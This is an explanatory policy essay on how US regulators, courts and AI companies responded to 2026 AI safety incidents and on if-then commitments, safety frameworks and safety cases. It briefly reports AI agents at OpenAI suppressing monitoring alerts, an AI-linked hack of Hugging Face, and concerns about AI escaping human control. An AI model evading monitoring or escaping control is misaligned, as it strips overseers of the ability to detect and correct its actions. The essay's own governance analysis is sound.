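The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already had authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. News of its investigation came one day after the self-regulatory accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic binding demands of more than 50 pages each, and it plans to question executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks.

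The states went furthest. In August a coalition of 15 demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta served a subpoena in October and sued in November. His two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on general California law that long predates frontier AI. He wants an injunction, the return of any profits from the conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for them. A court might find many more violations by counting each misled customer as one, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

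OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI company has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists the steps OpenAI says it has taken since July, including the technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

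### How much the information caused

Some of these responses would probably have happened anyway. The main House proposal for overseeing frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft written before the attack. Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act only two days after OpenAI's announcement, which is little time to write a detailed bill, so the news more likely determined its timing than its content. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, although the later demands included questions about safety incidents.

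The link between information and action is clearer for the repairs at OpenAI, the warnings to more than 100 organisations and California's lawsuit. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) identifies reports from OpenAI and outside researchers as the source material for Bonta's complaint, which he could not have written without them. He filed it 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, roughly the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, and a court order could take far longer.

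The two government responses with legal force used powers that existed before the evidence came out. A reader of Bullock's essay predicted something like this in July, writing that the weakening of the FTC's independence would leave the United States with "regulation by threat of litigation". He worried that this would reduce certainty and discourage small companies that could not survive a large verdict. One advantage of this kind of regulation is that it needs no new statute. The California case also supports the claim that information can lead to action through the courts when legislatures do nothing, at least where somebody has suffered an identifiable wrong.

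Acting on disclosures may also make companies less candid. Much of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. He would have had less evidence against a rival that had published nothing. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system addresses this problem. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, although the violation stays on record. Similar protection for AI developers would probably bring in more reports, but it would let some careless companies escape penalties. Compulsory reporting without that protection would need investigators able to catch companies that didn't report.

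The political effect is harder to judge. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined two issues, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about AI agents escaping. The new majority plans to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus to investigate the causes of AI failures, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. Its purpose resembles the NTSB's, but those contacts are a poor substitute for a permanent staff of investigators.

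The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when state and industry representatives debated federal preemption in Washington on 1 December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia, the Utah legislator, on a proposal to suspend state rules for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Without that change, a weak federal law could remove some of the few policy tools that existed in 2026.

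None of these responses depended on knowing which scenario holds. Hugging Face's systems were damaged on a specific date, and laws against deception and nuisance can deal with that kind of harm. If a developer instead reported that its research had doubled in speed, the finding would matter more for choosing between policies, but nobody would yet have been harmed, and a prosecutor would have little to bring to court. The response to the evidence that best separates the scenarios is therefore likely to be weaker than the response to the attack.

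Trahan's revision would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, which would supply that evidence. The power to slow the research after an alarming report would have to come from elsewhere. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to providing it, but it covers only systems whose operators offered them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover a company that used a new, unreleased model to automate its own research.

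## If-then commitments

OpenAI has promised to halt development if one of its models becomes able to fully automate AI research before the company has worked out adequate protections. Congress has passed no law requiring it to stop. OpenAI's promise is an if-then commitment, a promise or rule that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated protections must be in place or work stops. Supporters hope that people who settle on a response in advance are more likely to carry it out. That would strengthen the fifth and weakest premise of the argument for information-generating policies.

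Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. In his formula, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to provide them.

### From threshold to delay

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

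The ideal test would give such people the model, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. A human expert can also stand in for the model and answer volunteers' questions by chat, which shows where people most need advice. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler sets of chemistry and biology questions. Because all of these are approximations, Karnofsky suggests acting when the tests place a model near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

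Two protections must then be in place. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A company can test the first protection by hiring a red team, a group of people who attack the system, and approving the protection only if they fail. A developer that cannot provide both protections should neither release the model nor store it. In practice, it would have to stop development as its models approached the threshold.

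Three companies had published policies of this kind by the time Karnofsky wrote. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and included a pledge to pause if protections were not ready. OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named thresholds but let the company choose protections case by case. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

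### Why a sceptic might agree

Karnofsky presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never. The first group expects the commitments to bring important protections before long, while the second expects them to require little beyond some evaluations. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, makes the same case in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). He argues that people who think the dangers are far away "shouldn't be upset", since the policy will require nothing of them if they are right.

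He also describes how a commitment can change a company before any threshold is near. Managers tend to see safety work as a pleasant extra to the main business of developing products. Once they have promised not to release a model without certain protections, they realise that a missing protection could delay their next product, and they hire people to build it. This directly improves follow-through, and in the invented example of light and strict rules, better follow-through could reduce losses more than a better warning did.

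Painter's argument depends on the trigger seldom firing when there is no danger. In the example, a sceptic who gives fast progress a 5% chance has an expected loss of 5 under light rules. Under a commitment tied to the good warning, which sounds in 80% of fast worlds and 20% of gradual ones, her expected loss is 5.2, so she gives up almost nothing by agreeing to it. But if the commitment takes effect whenever nobody can rule the danger out, and this happens in 90% of fast worlds and 60% of gradual ones, her expected loss rises to 12.4. Someone who gave fast progress a 60% chance, and could not get strict rules at once, would prefer this more cautious trigger, because their expected loss would be 16.2, compared with 18.4 under the good warning. Real commitments are usually less burdensome than strict rules for a whole industry, because they apply to one model at a time. Even so, the two sides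 can agree on the form of a commitment and still disagree about how much evidence should trigger it.

### "Cannot rule out"

The companies have mostly applied safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, without waiting for confirmation. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 measures for Claude Opus 4, including filters that block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction and security meant to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took the same approach to biology in July 2025. Later that year it said it was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having reached that level.

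These are the best examples of commitments working. Both companies spent money and inconvenienced some legitimate users before anyone had proved a danger, and the commitments specified what to do when tests were inconclusive. But in each case the protections were ready and the company released the model, so the episodes tested only the requirement to have protections, not whether a company would stop work without them.

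Thresholds are also vague. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can give novices "meaningful" help, and its Critical level in cybersecurity if it can break into "many" well-protected systems. The standard for safeguards is even vaguer. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version does not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

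This vagueness led to a dispute in February 2026. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use of any model at the High cyber level, but its description of the risk refers to models that can also act independently for long periods. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models with both High cyber capability and long-term autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The wording matters legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

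More precise thresholds have a different problem in that they can register a change late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two ways for a model to reach its Critical threshold for self-improvement. One is to be a superhuman research scientist, which is hard to define. The other, which is measurable, is to bring about a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation. If "several months" means three, the company would have produced about three new generations before crossing the threshold. No other published threshold comes as close to distinguishing the fast scenario from the gradual one, but OpenAI labels the measurable version a lagging indicator.

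Karnofsky accepts much of this. He describes the early commitments as experiments and prototypes, many of which might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also thinks it will probably never be possible to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### The company as author and judge

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision. So the company that stands to lose a product also runs the tests, interprets the results and judges the protections.

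In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI at first promised that qualified and independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In the 2025 version, it promises outside evaluation of some models "when available and feasible". Painter worried in 2025 that companies would publish detailed evaluations that no technically skilled outsider would read, and he wanted researchers to review them as they review scientific papers.

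OpenAI made other changes in 2025. In 2023 it had said it would release a model only if the risk remaining after protections was "medium" or lower. It now says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, which is a matter of judgement. Fortune (2025) drew attention to a new clause under which OpenAI might release a model at the critical level if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards only if it confirms what the rival has done, finds that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

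Some revisions made the framework stricter. Under the 2023 version, a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or carry out novel attacks from start to finish. The 2025 version changed "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a threshold that a model would reach sooner. The critic who found the framework weak also praised OpenAI for taking the dangers of misbehaving models inside the company more seriously.

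Anthropic's revisions were more damaging to the idea of if-then commitments. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it switched on the ASL-3 measures, the company narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered some insiders with access to systems that handle the weights. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever protections were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. With several companies near the frontier, that exception could cover most situations in which the pledge mattered.

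Anthropic's defenders can answer that if one careful company pauses, it may only give the lead to a careless one. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early commitments might contain "escape clauses" for this case. Painter thought it "very likely" that companies would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival had. He wanted any company that crossed them to tell the government and the public that the risk was unacceptably high, and to ask the state to intervene. On that view, openly withdrawing a pledge is better than pretending to keep it, because legislators can see which rule the company would accept if it applied to everyone.

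Anthropic has partly followed that course. On 30 November 2026, nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for binding rules and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 8% that day, so the announcement did not obviously put investors off. This shows that a company can slow down without having promised to, but it leaves Anthropic alone to decide when the delay ends.

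### The Astra designation

OpenAI's 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until protections are in place, and development resumes only after an independent auditor confirms that they are adequate.

The real case was much more hurried. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests "over the past few days", the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

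On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and evaluation of Astra was continuing under the new controls. A significant number of tasks were still on hold, including the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, but only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions.

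OpenAI can argue that it kept its commitment, because the framework requires it to have "specified" protections, and it wrote new requirements and stopped whatever did not meet them. But most readers of "halt further development" would have expected training to stop, and nobody outside OpenAI had to confirm that the new standard was high enough. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. By then, the company was already applying its improvised rules to Astra.

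The commitment's influence is hard to separate from that of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says its two-week pause in training followed the attack, which did not involve Astra. But the Critical finding led OpenAI, after 7 August, to require monitoring of every use of Astra with software tools and to apply its strictest security rules to work on the model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it monitors, which is a lot for a company short of chips.

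The safeguards also improved. When OpenAI tested requests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. OpenAI itself decided whether these safeguards were enough for a model at the highest risk level.

The following table compares the main promises with what the companies did.

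| Commitment | Promise | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Provide stronger protections before releasing a model that needs them | Provided them in May 2025, without proof that the model needed them |
| Anthropic, pause pledge | Pause if protections are not ready | In February 2026, dropped the pledge for times when it lacks a significant lead |
| OpenAI, High cyber level | Add protections before release | Treated a model as High in February 2026 as a precaution |
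| OpenAI, Critical level | Halt development until it has specified Critical-level protections | Paused the Astra work that did not meet new controls and continued the rest |
| OpenAI, framework update | Expected to update it before any model reached Critical | Announced a rewrite 11 days after it could no longer rule out Critical |
| OpenAI, outside audits | In 2023, independent audits of its evaluations | In 2025, outside evaluation "when available and feasible" |

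The companies added protections when that allowed them to release a model, but weakened or reinterpreted promises that would have stopped development. The evidence comes from two companies and a handful of decisions, but the pattern is what one would expect when a company has to enforce its own promises.

### Protections that need a head start

A commitment fails if the required protection takes longer to build than the company has. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that hardening security needs "adequate lead time" and promised to forecast risks so that it could start early. It released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out Critical. That left about six months to prepare for a level that the framework described only in outline.

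Security against foreign governments is the hardest case. Painter says that people disagree about whether a company can achieve it and how long it could hold out against a determined state. If nobody knows how to provide the protection, keeping the commitment means an indefinite ban on the model, and the company will be strongly tempted to redefine the threshold or the protection. He adds that a start-up with 30 staff might have to move all of them from research to security to meet a demanding standard.

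Karnofsky warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments will be mature enough to contain them. The commitments are therefore weakest in the fast scenario, when a government most needs them to be carried out. They also cover few of the harms that matter most if progress is gradual. Karnofsky thinks they suit dangers that people can prevent at a definite point, and are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

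### Promises in place of rules

Voluntary commitments are easy to announce, and a legislature may treat them as a reason to pass nothing. In the invented example, if strict rules have an even chance of passing, a promise that displaces them is an improvement only if the company is more than 35% likely to honour it when the warning comes.

Karnofsky expected the promises to show regulators which tests and protections were practical, not to replace law. He imagined that governments could begin to regulate on that basis about two years after he wrote, around September 2026. This partly happened. SB 53 requires the kind of framework that companies had first published voluntarily, so the early policies gave legislators something to copy. But the White House accord of September 2026 again relied on promises, and the record of the previous year gave little reason to think companies would keep the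 expensive ones.

### Safety cases

Under an if-then commitment, work continues until somebody finds that a model has reached, or may have reached, a dangerous capability. A safety case reverses this default because the developer must first make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power regulators already rely on such arguments.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers be required to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers cannot yet predict. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use and required a safety review before a model moved from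 research to internal use, and again before its public release.

Safety cases fit the present state of testing better than thresholds do. A safety case can rest on evidence that the company could contain a dangerous model, so it need not show that the model is incapable of harm. Painter suggested that future triggers might use incident reports or figures on how much AI does inside a company. Policies that generate this information would then have a direct role, since a rule could take effect when, for instance, the measured pace of a developer's research doubled.

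But safety cases appeal less to sceptics, because a developer must write one for every frontier run, whether or not danger ever appears. People who think the fast scenario is fiction therefore bear the full burden. OpenAI also still reviews its own arguments, with oversight from a board committee.

### Triggers in treaties and law

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in late 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. Developers of general AI could continue if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002% a year, which the group cites as the accepted level for nuclear reactors.

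The treaty would remove the two main weaknesses of company promises, because a developer would neither judge its own test nor gain by defecting to keep up with a foreign rival. It would still have the others, including the difficulty of estimating small risks. Reactor engineers can estimate them from decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for loss of control over AI. Critics have also objected that the treaty would let countries race to the brink and hope that they could stop there, and that the proposal lacked an explanation of how rivals would check on each other. The information-sharing agreement that the United States and China reached in September 2026 falls far short of such a treaty.

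American companies have proposed domestic versions. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) covers a confidential Anthropic draft, obtained by Politico, that would let the government block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Because these thresholds are based on future harm rather than capability, officials and companies would argue about forecasts.

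The five principles that Amodei published on 30 November are broader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Amodei wants a law against training or deploying more capable models unless the developer meets matching safety standards. Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to build its successor. The wait does not depend on a test result, so a company could not avoid it by interpreting its evaluations generously. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. It also reports that Amodei thinks a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments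 is enough to endanger the public.

OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing shared thresholds, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures and that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

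Some legislators want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Casar says the country must outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban is also conditional, since it would restrict little if nobody could build superintelligent AI, but somebody would still have to decide when a model had become too powerful. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade him.

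As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a law that automatically stops a model's training or release when tests find a specified capability. The European Union comes closest. Companies that sign its Code of Practice promise to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but officials must decide to do so case by case.

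California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework. The developer may still rewrite the framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York came nearer to a fixed trigger in June 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have barred the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act, which the governor negotiated, left out that ban.

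On the day Amodei published his principles, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that legislation in Washington had largely stalled. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but President Trump could veto it.
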